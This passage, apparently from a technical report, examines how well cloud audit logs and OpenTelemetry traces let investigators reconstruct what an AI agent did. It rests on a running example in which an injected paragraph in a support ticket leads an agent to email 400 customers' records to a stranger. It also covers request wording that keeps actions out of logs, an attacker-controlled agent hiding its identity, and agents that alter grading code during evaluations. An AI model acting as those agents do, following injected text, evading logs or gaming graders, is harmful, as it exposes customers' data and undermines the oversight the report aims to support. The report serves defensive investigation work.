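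Microsoft's position on the CVE is defensible, because customers had nothing to install, but its decision not to notify anyone is much harder to defend. The fix improved only later records. Only the customer can deal with the incomplete ones already in the log, by reopening an investigation that relied on them or by warning a court or regulator about the gaps. Pistachio gives the example of healthcare companies that depend on the audit log to meet US privacy rules. A short notice with the affected dates would have been enough, and Microsoft could have sent one without issuing a CVE. Without it, many customers knew less about their own logs than the attackers they needed to catch, who, as heise online points out, had probably known about the trick since the Black Hat talk.

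### What an empty search proves

The lack of a log event is evidence that an action didn't happen only to the extent that the log reliably records that action. Investigators often rely on such evidence to conclude that nobody changed a setting or opened a file.

Say an investigator starts out thinking there is a probability *p* that someone made the change, and the log captures such changes with probability *r*. If the search finds nothing, and the log never contains false entries, the probability that someone made the change anyway is

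*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*).

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that someone made a change, then searches the log and finds no record of one. If the log captures 99% of changes, the probability that a change was made falls to about 1%. If the log captures half of them, the probability falls to 33%. If it captures none, as with Datadog's four events in September 2025, the probability stays at 50%.

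Nobody can determine *r* from the log. *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (Graslie, 2026), a guide for the SANS training institute, describes the same problem in the copies of Microsoft's events that companies load into their own search tools. Copilot and Power Platform events can be missing from a copy if one subscription setting is not in place. By default, a standard table of Office events holds about 40% of the unified log's activity, and nothing in the data shows that the rest is absent.

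The person under investigation may also influence *r*. In Korman's case, the wording of a request determined whether the file appeared in the record. Even if the log had captured 99% of ordinary requests, it could have missed nearly all the requests an investigator cares about, those from someone who knew which wording kept the file out of the record.

### Testing the log on a schedule

A company can measure *r* for itself by doing on purpose what Datadog did by chance, and then repeating it.

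1. List the actions that would matter in an investigation, with the event and the fields that each should produce.
2. Perform them on a test agent and test files that contain no real data, and note the exact times.
3. Wait for the records to arrive, then search for each one.
4. Raise an alert for every record that is missing or incomplete.

Unlike most security alerts, this one fires when an expected event does not appear. The list in the first step should come from testing as well as the documentation. A reply to sachinajjaplar on the forum recommends testing each administrative action separately and recording the event name that actually appears in the log.

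*Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) describes a practical test of whether Copilot conversations are being recorded. A test user sends a harmless prompt containing a unique marker, notes the time, and waits at least a day before looking for the record. Bertram uses the test to diagnose a fault that someone has already noticed, but a script could run it every morning.

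Checking whether auditing is switched on does not confirm that every event is being logged. Bertram warns that one command for reading the setting always returns "False" in one of Microsoft's two administration tools, even when auditing is on. In Datadog's test, auditing was working but did not record those four events.

The script must also distinguish a search that is still running from one that found nothing. In Topedia's test, audit searches over a 90-day window took seven minutes on one day and three hours and 20 minutes on another. Each run should also include an action whose event is known to be logged reliably. In Datadog's test, this action was creating the agent. Because that event appeared, the researchers knew that the log and their search both worked, and that the problem lay with the missing events. If no events appear at all, the search itself is the more likely cause. It is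 worth running the check in both Purview and the company's own search tool to catch the losses that Graslie describes.

One successful test is weak evidence that logging works if the fault is intermittent. If an event reaches the log half the time, a single test has a 50% chance of missing the problem, while five tests would all pass only about 3% of the time. If the log loses one event in ten at random, it takes 29 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, which means about a month of daily tests or more than half a year of weekly ones.

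The test results are worth keeping for as long as the logs. An investigator with a history of daily tests could see that the authentication event was logged until 11 November and missing from the 12th, and could give less weight to an empty search from the 12th onward. Companies without such a history had to wait for Datadog to publish its findings, and still don't know when the first gap began.

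The test agent creates a small risk because its changes will set off the company's ordinary alerts, and staff will be tempted to exempt it from them. An attacker could then use an agent that nobody watches. It is safer to let the alerts fire and have the script match each one to a planned test, which also confirms that the alerts work.

Scheduled tests cover only the actions somebody thought to include. A daily test that requested an ordinary summary might have passed for months while Korman's flaw was open, so the company should add a test for each gap that researchers publish. A script can also save each real agent's authentication and logging settings every day and compare them with the previous day's. If a setting has changed and the log has no event for it, the company has found both the change and a gap in the log. This check would miss a change that someone reversed between two snapshots.

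## Google Cloud and AWS: what is logged by default

Events were missing from Microsoft's audit log mostly because of faults, and customers could not restore them. On Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS), events are more likely to be missing because nobody switched the log on. Both companies record changes to an agent's set-up by default, but logging what the agent then does is mostly optional and, on AWS, often costs extra.

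### Google's audit logs

Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform is a service for building and running models and agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* sorts nearly all of its operations into two logs. The Admin Activity log covers operations that change settings or metadata, and customers can't turn it off. The Data Access log covers operations that read settings, and operations that read or write users' data. It stays off until the customer enables it. (A third log, for changes that Google's own systems make, is always on, but on this platform it has only one kind of entry.)

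For the features that an agent is most likely to use, the division looks like this:

| Feature | Always in the log | In the log only with Data Access enabled |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, which an agent keeps between conversations | Creating, changing, deleting and rolling back | Viewing and retrieving |
| Sandbox, an isolated environment for running code | Creating, deleting and taking a snapshot | Viewing, and running code |
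| Session, the stored history of a conversation | Nothing | Creating, reading, changing, adding an event and deleting |
| Endpoint, the address that receives requests for a model | Creating, changing, deleting, and deploying a model | Viewing, and sending the model a request |

Suppose an injected paragraph led the retailer's support agent to save a false fact in its memory. The default log would show when the agent saved the fact, but not the later conversations in which it retrieved it, so the retailer couldn't tell how many customers had received a wrong answer as a result.

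Sessions are a bigger problem. If the agent uses them, the stored session may be the retailer's best transcript of a conversation. Deleting a session counts as writing user data, so under the default settings someone could do it without leaving an entry in the audit log.

Google also lists the deletion of a search index among the operations that read settings, which would leave the deletion out of the default log. This may be a mistake in the documentation, and a company could check in a few minutes by deleting a test index and looking for the entry. The list doesn't include any operation for deploying an agent or sending it a request. These actions may still be recorded, but a company shouldn't rely on that until it has seen them in its own log.

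An entry contains the time, the target of the operation, the service that wrote the entry, the caller's IP address and sometimes service-specific information. Google may redact some callers' identities and addresses. Google describes no field for a prompt, a tool's arguments or a tool's result. An entry for a new session event would therefore probably show that the software added something at 09:14, but not the text itself. Google has a separate service for traces, Cloud Trace, and its audit page lists no identifier that links an audit entry to a trace.

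Permissions can also make the log look emptier than it is. An investigator with Google's Logs Viewer role can read Admin Activity entries but not Data Access entries in the default storage location. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* says that viewing Data Access entries in the console requires the Private Logs Viewer role.

The Gemini Enterprise app, where employees chat with agents, has separate logging. According to Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging*, an administrator must first turn on the app's observability settings. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google does not record what users read and write during chats unless the customer enables Data Access logs for the API behind the app, and that logging prompts and responses requires another setting in the app's console. A company that has enabled Data Access logs for Agent Platform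 could easily assume that this covers the app too.

### What CloudTrail records

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for using models. Its AgentCore products host agents and give them memory and a gateway to their tools. CloudTrail, the audit log for all of AWS, divides its entries into management events and data events.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* lists ten management events for the gateway, such as creating a gateway or changing one of the tools behind it. They include viewing a gateway's settings, which Google would put in the optional log. CloudTrail records management events from the day a customer opens an account. Its Event history keeps them for 90 days, separately for each region, and nobody can alter them there. To keep them longer, the customer has to set up a trail, which copies events to the customer's storage, or a CloudTrail database called an event data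 store.

When an agent uses a tool through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, CloudTrail treats the call as a data event. Data events are off by default, cost extra and never appear in CloudTrail's Event history. AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources* tells customers to create a trail manually before they can collect any.

AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* includes sample entries from these paid logs. The entry for a successful call contains the tool's name, the time, the caller's network address and whether the tool returned an error. AWS replaces the arguments and the result with the word "REDACTED". An investigator could establish that the support agent had used the customer-query tool at 09:14, but not that it had asked for the northern region.

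The gateway doesn't use AWS's normal credentials, so the usual identity field in the sample reads "anonymous". The caller's identity is further down, in claims copied from their token, including a "sub" claim that identifies the token's subject. AWS advises customers to use a random identifier there rather than an email address, which is sensible for privacy but means that an investigator also needs the directory that matches identifiers to people. The gateway also records errors outside CloudTrail's standard error field, so a security team that searches that field for refused calls would miss the gateway's refusals.

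### Two addresses for the same models

Bedrock's audit defaults depend on which endpoint an agent uses. Each call through the bedrock-runtime endpoint produces a free management event. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, a model call through the bedrock-mantle endpoint is a data event, so the customer has to enable logging and pay for it. The log entry includes the model's name and a few settings, but not the prompt. Searches and alerts that look for bedrock-runtime's event source don't pick up bedrock-mantle's events.

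To keep the text, a customer has to turn on a separate feature, model invocation logging, which is also off by default. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* says the feature collects the full request and response for every supported model call in the account and region where it is turned on, along with the role that made the call. (A role is a set of permissions that software or a person can take on.) Because each request contains the whole context, the entry for the last call in a short run is close to a complete transcript.

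However, invocation logging works only for bedrock-runtime. If a team moves its agent to bedrock-mantle, perhaps because its code already uses an SDK that works there, this log stops recording the agent's prompts. Under the default settings, CloudTrail also stops recording its model calls. The agent's behaviour would not reveal the change, and the team would depend on the agent's own traces for the text.

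AWS says it stores invocation logs "until the logging configuration is deleted". The logs go to the customer's own storage, so this probably refers to how long AWS keeps collecting them, and a company would benefit from setting its own retention period for the stored logs.

### AgentCore's traces

AgentCore's traces can supply the details that CloudTrail leaves out. They use the open OpenTelemetry format, and AWS's monitoring service, CloudWatch, stores them. In *I tried out the new feature where Amazon Bedrock AgentCore trace spans*, Jinno (2026) deployed a small agent with a tool for adding two numbers and asked it for 125 plus 417, and the trace spans contained the question.

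Jinno then changed the tool to reject numbers above 1,000 and asked for 2,000 plus 500. The tool returned an error, and the agent mentioned the limit but still answered 2,500. Starting from the error message, Jinno took the trace identifier, searched the same group of logs for it, and found the user's question, the arguments the model had chosen and the tool's reply. An investigator at the retailer would need the same three things. The test was tiny and Jinno knew what to look for, but it shows that the spans can hold this content and that searching for the identifier can find it.

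A given company may not have these traces. AWS says that customers must first complete a one-time set-up of a CloudWatch feature called Transaction Search, and AWS's *Getting started* adds that the full range of data requires tracing software in the agent's code. Jinno's deployment tool, the AgentCore command line, switched on Transaction Search and generated code that included the tracing library. A colleague who deployed an agent another way could end up with no spans, without either of them having made a decision about logging.

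AgentCore gives each agent created since 20 July 2026 its own log group for spans. Older agents send their spans to a log group shared by the whole account, unless the owner changes a setting. AWS's *AgentCore generate memory observability data* says that AgentCore produces metrics for memory by default, but spans and logs only if the customer enables them.

### Telling one agent from another

When an agent on AWS calls another AWS service, such as a database, CloudTrail normally records the role the agent was using. If the retailer's support agent and its invoicing agent share a role, an investigator may not be able to tell their calls apart. The same problem can occur with Google's log entries when two agents share an account.

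AWS began to address this in December 2026, when its chief executive, Matt Garman, announced IAM for Agents at the re:Invent conference. It will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026). Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview of what appears to be the same feature. AWS bases each identity on evidence from the service that runs the agent, and customers can use it in CloudTrail to see which of several agents sharing a role took an action. The preview covers AgentCore and Amazon's Kubernetes service.

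This is an improvement, and basing the identity on the hosting service is better than letting the agent name itself. But an identity in CloudTrail helps only with events that CloudTrail records, and neither report mentions a change to which events it records. If data event logging is off, the retailer still has no record of the agent's calls through the gateway.

Agents on employees' laptops need a different solution because they act with the employee's own AWS access. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, points out that coding agents already identify themselves to the programs they start. Claude Code, for example, sets a variable containing its session identifier, and Codex and Amp do something similar. A company's login system can copy that information into the token it issues, so that the token states whether a person or an agent is acting, which agent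 it is and which session it belongs to. Trusted identity propagation, a recently extended AWS feature, then carries those claims into CloudTrail. An engineer investigating a deleted storage bucket could trace the deletion event to the agent session that caused it.

Steele assumes that agents are generally not malicious and don't try to hide, which is reasonable for most accidents. But an agent under an attacker's control might remove the variable before acting. Unless the login system could detect the agent another way, the log would then show the agent's actions as the engineer's.

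### From the trace to the other service's log

Within AgentCore, the trace identifier links an agent's records. Documentation by the log-analysis company Sumo Logic includes a sample log from AgentCore's hosting service, in which a single entry contains the request's content and the request, session, trace and span identifiers.

Records are harder to link once a call leaves the agent. AWS's sample gateway event has no trace identifier, so an investigator would have to match it to a span by tool, user and time. The event does have a "downstreamRequestIds" field, which AWS doesn't explain. The sample call is to a tool that lists a database's tables, and the field presumably holds the identifier of the request the gateway then made. If so, an investigator could search for that identifier in the database's CloudTrail entries, provided there are any.

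Developers can close some of the gap by having the agent's software add the trace identifier to every model call as a tag, since invocation log entries have a field for tags supplied by the caller. On bedrock-mantle, AWS copies such tags into CloudTrail for calls in OpenAI's format, but it lists no tag field for calls in Anthropic's format. AWS warns that it copies the tags word for word, so they shouldn't contain customers' names.

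On Google Cloud, an investigator who has only the audit fields Google describes would have to match entries by time, target and caller, which is unreliable on a busy support desk.

### The support agent under four settings

Suppose the retailer runs its support agent on each platform in turn. The mail service belongs to another company, and the customer table is in a database that doesn't log reads by default. On AWS, the agent reaches its tools through the AgentCore gateway and its model through bedrock-runtime.

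"Default" means nobody has changed a logging setting or, on AWS, turned on Transaction Search. "Full" means every relevant audit log is on, including the database's, and the developers have added tracing that captures content. On AWS, "full" also includes model invocation logging.

| Question | Google, default | Google, full | AWS, default | AWS, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent and version? | Not for this run | The account in the audit log; name and version if the spans carry them | The role that called the model, which other agents may share | The agent, from its log group; the version if the spans carry it |
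| Acting for whom? | No | The user, if the developers put one in the trace | No, unless the role's session name identifies the employee | The subject of the token, if it was the employee's |
| What did it read? | No | The ticket's text, in the trace | No | The ticket's text, in the trace and the invocation log |
| What did it do, with which arguments? | No | The calls and arguments, in the trace; the database log confirms the read | That it called a model | The tools, in CloudTrail; the arguments, in the trace and the invocation log |
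| What data left? | No | The 400 rows, in the trace; dispatch only in the mail company's log | No | The 400 rows, in the trace and the invocation log; dispatch only in the mail company's log |
| Who or what permitted it? | Changes to permissions and policies | The same, plus any check that the developers traced | Changes to the gateway and its tools, for 90 days | The same, plus the token's permissions and times |

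The retailer can't properly answer any of the first five questions on either platform with the default settings. AWS is slightly better because its free events show that some agent was calling a model that morning.

If the retailer's customer table were in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, the query would leave a log entry even under Google Cloud's default settings. BigQuery is an exception because customers can't turn off its Data Access logs.

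The full settings give much better answers, and nearly all of the improvement in the third, fourth and fifth rows comes from traces and invocation logs. The additional audit logs mainly confirm that the events happened. This is valuable when the agent's own software is suspect, but the retailer couldn't work out whom to warn from that confirmation alone.

The last row improves most on AWS. The gateway event includes the token's permissions and its issue and expiry times. In AWS's sample, the login system issued the token six seconds before the call, and it was valid for an hour. An investigator could tell a fresh grant from one the agent had held since nine o'clock. If the retailer also used AgentCore's policy component, the logs could include spans for that component's decisions, which AWS displays alongside the gateway's data. None of these records would show that the employee wanted the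 export.

### Why the defaults are coarse

Volume is the obvious reason this logging is off by default. When Jinno's agent added two numbers, a search for the trace identifier returned 45 records: 10 spans, 22 structured log entries and 13 lines of program output. At that rate, an agent that handled 10,000 tickets a day would write 450,000 records a day, and a real ticket takes more steps than an addition. If a provider turned this logging on for everybody, many customers would pay for logs they never read.

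A log of full prompts grows faster than the number of calls, because each request repeats the context so far. If the first request has size *c* and each later one is larger by *d*, the requests in a run of *n* calls add up to

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2.

If the first request is 10 KB and each later one is 5 KB larger than the last, ten calls produce a 325 KB log and a hundred calls produce one of nearly 26 MB. A run ten times as long therefore produces a log about 79 times as large. Software that shortens the context during the run would reduce the log's size.

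Long runs also reach a size limit. AWS invocation logs keep request and response bodies of up to 100 KB in the entry itself, and larger ones have to go to S3, its file-storage service. In this example, the requests pass 100 KB at the twentieth call. A company that sends its invocation logs only to CloudWatch, with no S3 location for large items, should expect to lose bodies over 100 KB, which come from the long runs that are hardest to reconstruct without them.

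The other reason is sensitive content. The invocation log would hold at least four copies of the 400 leaked rows: one in the request that follows the query, one in the model's response that writes the email, and two in the next request, which includes both the query result and the email. Traces are easier to protect, because AWS keeps a separate log group for each agent, so a company can set access and encryption separately for each agent's records. Google's extra viewer role also limits access in the default storage location, but if a company moves the entries to its own storage location, anyone with permission to read logs there can read them.

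These are good reasons not to record every prompt by default. They are weaker for the gateway's data events, because AWS has already removed the arguments and results. The events still contain a tool's name, a time and a token's claims, which are much less sensitive than the customer table and fairly small. Cost is almost the only reason to leave these events off, and a company that can afford only one extra log could reasonably start with them.

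Some of the providers' advice on cost can make investigations harder. AWS notes that a busy gateway can quickly produce thousands of logs and tells customers to be mindful of how long they enable data events. That suits a developer fixing a current bug, but it doesn't help with an incident that nobody notices for a week. Google Cloud suggests that customers whose Data Access logs exceed their logging allotment could filter them out of Cloud Logging. The logs would still be shown as enabled, but an investigator would find none of the filtered logs unless the company had sent a copy elsewhere.

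### Turning on the logs after an incident

The retailer learns of the fraud a week after the export. If it had been using the default settings, it can enable all the logging options that afternoon, which will help if the attacker tries again but won't create entries for the week before.

Some evidence would remain. On AWS, the retailer could download the 90 days of management events before the oldest expire and check whether anyone had recently added a tool to the gateway. On Google Cloud, the stored session might still exist. The ticket, including the injected paragraph, may still be in the ticket system, and the mail company should have a record of the message.

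The retailer could also give the same ticket to a copy of the agent. If the copy tries to export customer data, the attack works, which is decent evidence about the cause. But the model might choose different arguments on a second run, and if the copy doesn't attempt the export, that wouldn't show that the original attack had failed.

The arguments of the original query are much harder to recover. The mail company's log might show a message of about 40 KB, enough for 400 rows of a hundred characters, but the retailer could not tell from the size which region the rows came from. Without a copy of the message or a record of the query, it could not show that the agent had asked only for the northern region, and it might have to warn every customer in the table.

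## OpenTelemetry traces, and how well failures can be found in them

On both Google Cloud and AWS, the retailer would have learned most about its support agent's run from traces. AWS uses a trace format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes standards and software for monitoring programs. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out most of the text that an investigation depends on. Even when a trace is complete, somebody has to read it and work out which step went wrong.

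### How software builds a trace

Monitoring code, called instrumentation, runs inside the agent's software or the libraries it uses. When a task arrives, the instrumentation opens a span, records the start time and generates a trace identifier and a span identifier. When the software starts a step of that task, the instrumentation opens another span with the same trace identifier and stores the first span's identifier as its parent. It closes each span with an end time and, if the step failed, an error. The software then sends the spans to a storage system, often through a separate program called the Collector.

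Spans also have attributes, which are named values such as the name of a model. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions specify these names. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, explains why shared names are needed: two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. (Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that exports this kind of data.)

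Three kinds of span cover most of an agent's loop. An `invoke_agent` span covers the run, a `chat` span covers one call to the model, and an `execute_tool` span covers one tool call. The conventions also give each attribute a level:

- Instrumentation must always record a required attribute.
- It must record a conditionally required attribute when a stated condition holds, which is usually that the value is available.
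- It should normally record a recommended attribute.
- It records an opt-in attribute only if someone has switched it on.

### The support agent's run as a trace

Here is the run in which the support agent emailed 400 customers' details to a stranger. The identifiers and token counts are made up. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about four characters of ordinary English.

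| Span | Parent | Name | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | `invoke_agent support-agent` | | |
| 2 | 1 | `chat model-x` | 1,900 | 40 |
| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool read_ticket` | | |
| 4 | 1 | `chat model-x` | 2,400 | 60 |
| 5 | 1 | `execute_tool query_customers` | | |
| 6 | 1 | `chat model-x` | 12,500 | 10,100 |
| 7 | 1 | `execute_tool send_email` | | |
| 8 | 1 | `chat model-x` | 22,700 | 150 |
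| 9 | 1 | `execute_tool close_ticket` | | |

The next table lists the main attributes of three of these spans. The levels follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| Span | Attribute | Value | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `gen_ai.operation.name` | invoke_agent | Required |
| 1 | `gen_ai.provider.name` | aws.bedrock | Required |
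| 1 | `gen_ai.agent.name` | support-agent | Conditionally required |
| 1 | `gen_ai.agent.version` | 2.3 | Conditionally required |
| 1 | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | conv_7f31 | Conditionally required |
| 4 | `gen_ai.request.model` | model-x | Conditionally required |
| 4 | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 2,400 | Recommended |
| 4 | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 60 | Recommended |
| 4 | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | The agent's standing instructions | Opt-in |
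| 4 | `gen_ai.input.messages` | The employee's request and the ticket, with the injected paragraph | Opt-in |
| 4 | `gen_ai.output.messages` | The model's request to query the northern region | Opt-in |
| 5 | `gen_ai.tool.name` | query_customers | Recommended |
| 5 | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | call_91c | Recommended |
| 5 | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | region: north | Opt-in |
| 5 | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The 400 rows | Opt-in |

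The default settings omit the five opt-in rows. An investigator could still establish that version 2.3 of the support agent read a ticket, queried the customer table, sent an email and closed the ticket, but the injected paragraph, the region and the outside address would be missing. The trace would show the same four steps if the agent had looked up one customer and told her where her parcel was.

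The token counts are the only hint that something was wrong. The model's input grew by about 10,000 tokens after the query, and the model then wrote about 10,000 tokens before the email went out. That is roughly 40,000 characters, or 400 rows of 100 characters. A reply about a parcel needs only a few hundred characters. A security team could set an alert for that pattern without storing any customer's details. The team would learn that the agent had probably copied something large into an email, but not what it had copied or whom the email was for.

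Every step in this trace has the agent's run as its parent, so the tree of parent links shows the order of the steps but not that the ticket led to the query. The tool call identifier is a more specific link because it appears in both the model's output message and the tool's span. When message content is turned off, the identifier appears only in the tool's span.

With full capture, the trace also records the query's arguments twice, once as the model wrote them and once as the tool received them. If the two copies differ, the agent's software changed the request before it reached the tool. An investigator would want to know that before blaming the model.

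### Where the text can go

OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Developers can choose to record this text on the spans, which suits test systems and other places where the volume is manageable and the storage meets privacy rules. For production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and recording a reference to it on the span.

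The retailer would probably choose separate storage. Its engineers could then see which steps were slow without being able to read customers' details, and an investigator could get access to the text after an incident.

To store the text separately, the agent's software passes it to a function that the company supplies, called a hook, which may change both the text and the span. The company can use the hook to remove card numbers, but an investigator needs to know what was removed. OpenTelemetry has also not yet specified how a span should refer to text stored elsewhere, and the page has only a "TODO" for that guidance. Each company therefore has to design its own link and make sure it still works when someone needs it a year later.

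### Conventions without a stable version

OpenTelemetry has not declared its conventions for agents stable. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), version 1.42.0 of the main conventions, in June 2026, moved everything about generative AI to a separate repository so that the group responsible could work at its own pace. Wang reports that the new repository labels the conventions "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Version 1.41 is therefore the last numbered version of the main conventions to define the generative AI conventions in full.

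OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. It also stopped recording each message as a separate event, because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search and connect. Version 1.41 added a span for workflows and split the `invoke_agent` span into one for agents on a remote service and one for agents inside the same program.

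An investigator who searches a year of stored traces for `gen_ai.provider.name` could miss the older ones. Current traces may use old names too, since OpenTelemetry tells libraries that follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep their existing names unless a developer sets an environment variable. Two of the retailer's agents could therefore record the same fact under different names at the same time. A list of which library versions each agent used, and when, helps an investigator work out which names to search for.

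### Why a debugging trace can fail as evidence

#### Sampling

Busy companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Suppose a company keeps each run with probability *s*, and a fault affects *k* runs. The probability that it keeps at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

If a company keeps traces of 1% of its runs and a bug affects 500 runs, the probability that it has at least one trace of the bug is over 99%. One example is often enough for an engineer to fix the bug, so sampling does little harm to debugging. But the attack on the retailer affected only one run, and the probability of having that trace is 1%. If the attacker had sent three such tickets, the retailer would need all three traces to know whom to warn. Even if it kept traces of half its runs, it would have all three only one time in eight.

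The result also depends on when the software decides whether to keep a trace. In head sampling, it decides at the start of the run, before the agent has read the ticket. OpenTelemetry asks instrumentation to supply a few attributes in time for this decision, such as the operation, provider and model, but none of them distinguishes a malicious ticket from an ordinary one.

In tail sampling, the Collector waits until it has the run's spans and then applies rules to decide whether to keep them. A common rule is to keep runs that were slow or had errors. That rule would have discarded the retailer's trace, because nothing in the run failed. A better rule would keep every run in which the agent sent an email or the model wrote more than a few thousand tokens. Datadog reports that a June update to the Collector's tail sampler allows more complex rules about what to exclude, which makes rules like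 these easier to combine.

The retailer could also sample only the spans and keep the text of every run, with its trace identifier. The hook for storing text separately makes this possible, because OpenTelemetry's guidance is to call it whether or not the span is in the sample. This would protect the most valuable evidence, but it would save less money than sampling everything because the text takes up most of the storage.

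Spans can also go missing after the software has created them, because the Collector holds outgoing data in a queue that can fill up. Datadog reports that a past change reversed the default behaviour for a full queue, and that much online advice is still wrong about it. A company that relies on traces as evidence should overload a test Collector and count the spans that arrive.

#### Steps without a span

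A tool call has a span only if some code creates one. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to manually instrument any tool calls that automatic instrumentation does not cover, but they don't have to. Wang notes that agent spans also appear only if the framework or its instrumentation emits them.

Adding tracing to a framework (a library for building agents) takes continuing work. The steps are to find suitable places in the framework to attach the tracing code, map the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result, and maintain it as the framework changes (OpenTelemetry, 2026). If an update moves the function that runs tools, the tool spans may stop appearing while the agent keeps working as before.

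A missing span would not leave an obvious gap in the trace. Without span 7 in the retailer's trace, the agent would seem to have queried the table and then closed the ticket. But OpenTelemetry recommends recording why the model stopped writing, in the attribute `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`, and with many providers its value shows when the model stopped to request a tool. If that value appears and no tool span follows, a span is probably missing. A script could check every trace for this.

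#### Approvals, delegations and users

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) lists the steps in an agent's work that a company needs to govern. These include tool calls, data access, delegations to other agents, requests for human oversight, and changes to how the application's parts fit together. The paper treats an approval as a separate step, a checkpoint where the run pauses until a person gives permission or more information.

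OpenTelemetry has spans for tool calls and document retrieval, but its published list of operations has no entry for a person's approval. If one agent delegates work to another, the trace may show an `invoke_agent` span inside the first agent's run. That span shows that the call took place, but not what authority the first agent had or passed on. The attributes for an agent's run also don't include the user it is acting for. A trace that follows the conventions exactly could therefore fail to answer two of the retailer's six questions, namely whom the agent was acting for and who or what permitted the export.

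Developers can add their own attributes to record these facts, and careful teams will. But each company will choose different names, so a monitoring product can't interpret the attributes unless it is configured to recognize them.

A recent change to OpenTelemetry's main specification should at least make such attributes easier to apply. Datadog describes a feature called context-scoped attributes, which lets a developer attach a value once to everything recorded within a scope. The retailer could attach the employee's identifier at the start of a run, and every model call and tool call would then include it. The feature is optional, and the libraries for each programming language still have to add it.

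It would help with conversation identifiers too. The monitoring company Honeycomb requires `gen_ai.conversation.id` on every span to group a conversation, but OpenTelemetry doesn't list that attribute for tool spans. If a developer follows only the OpenTelemetry conventions, the tool calls could be missing from Honeycomb's view of the conversation.

#### Calls to another company

When one program calls another, it can put the trace identifier and the current span's identifier in the request, using a web standard called Trace Context. The receiving program can then open its own span with the caller's span as its parent. OpenTelemetry's conventions for the Model Context Protocol use the same standard, so a trace can continue from an agent into a tool server.

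This works only if both sides take part. The retailer's mail company may ignore the identifier or start a new trace at its own boundary, a reasonable precaution against outside data. Even if it continues the trace, it will send its spans to its own storage. The retailer's trace would end with a successful call to the mail service. If the mail company had logged the identifier, the retailer could ask it to search for that value.

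Trace storage may not prevent someone from changing a span later, so a company that expects a dispute may also want tamper-evident records.

### Finding the error in a complete trace

Even if the retailer avoids all of these problems and has the full text of every span, nobody will read all 10,000 tickets a day. The company will probably ask a language model to find the ones where something went wrong. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested how well models do this.

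*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collects 148 traces of agents doing web research or fixing software, in a format based on OpenTelemetry. Human annotators marked 841 errors, almost six per trace, and recorded the location and type of each. Models then had to read each trace and produce the same list. The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on the strictest measure, which required both the right location and the right type.

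*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, annotators named the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then asked a model to identify both. They gave it the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

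These scores come from models that are several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what a model can do with a trace today. But the tasks still help show what makes a trace hard to read. Both benchmarks supplied the text of the run, so missing content does not explain the low scores. The models had to find a small mistake in a long record, and naming the step was much harder than naming the agent. The retailer has only one agent, so it only needs to find the step.

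The definition of a decisive step is hard to apply to the retailer's run. The export would not have happened if the agent had never read the ticket, but reading tickets was its job. The first mistake was the model's decision, in span 4, to follow the paragraph and request the northern region. A developer might reasonably point instead to the decision to give the agent access to the whole customer table, but the trace does not record that decision.

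Neither benchmark was about attacks, so the results apply only loosely to the retailer. An attack that leaves an outside email address in both the ticket and the tool's arguments may be easier to find than an ordinary reasoning error. It may also be harder to find, because an attacker has a motive to make each step look routine.

### What a score leaves out

Evaluators face a similar problem when they test agents before release. Most benchmarks check the final result and report how often the agent passed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores can mislead and that evaluators need to examine the run logs.

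They give three reasons. A score can be too high because agents find leaked answers or change the code that grades them, or too low because faulty tests fail correct work. An accurate score can still predict little about real use. In one study they cite, the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the fixes that passed a popular coding benchmark. Finally, a score can hide harm, because an agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a code repository.

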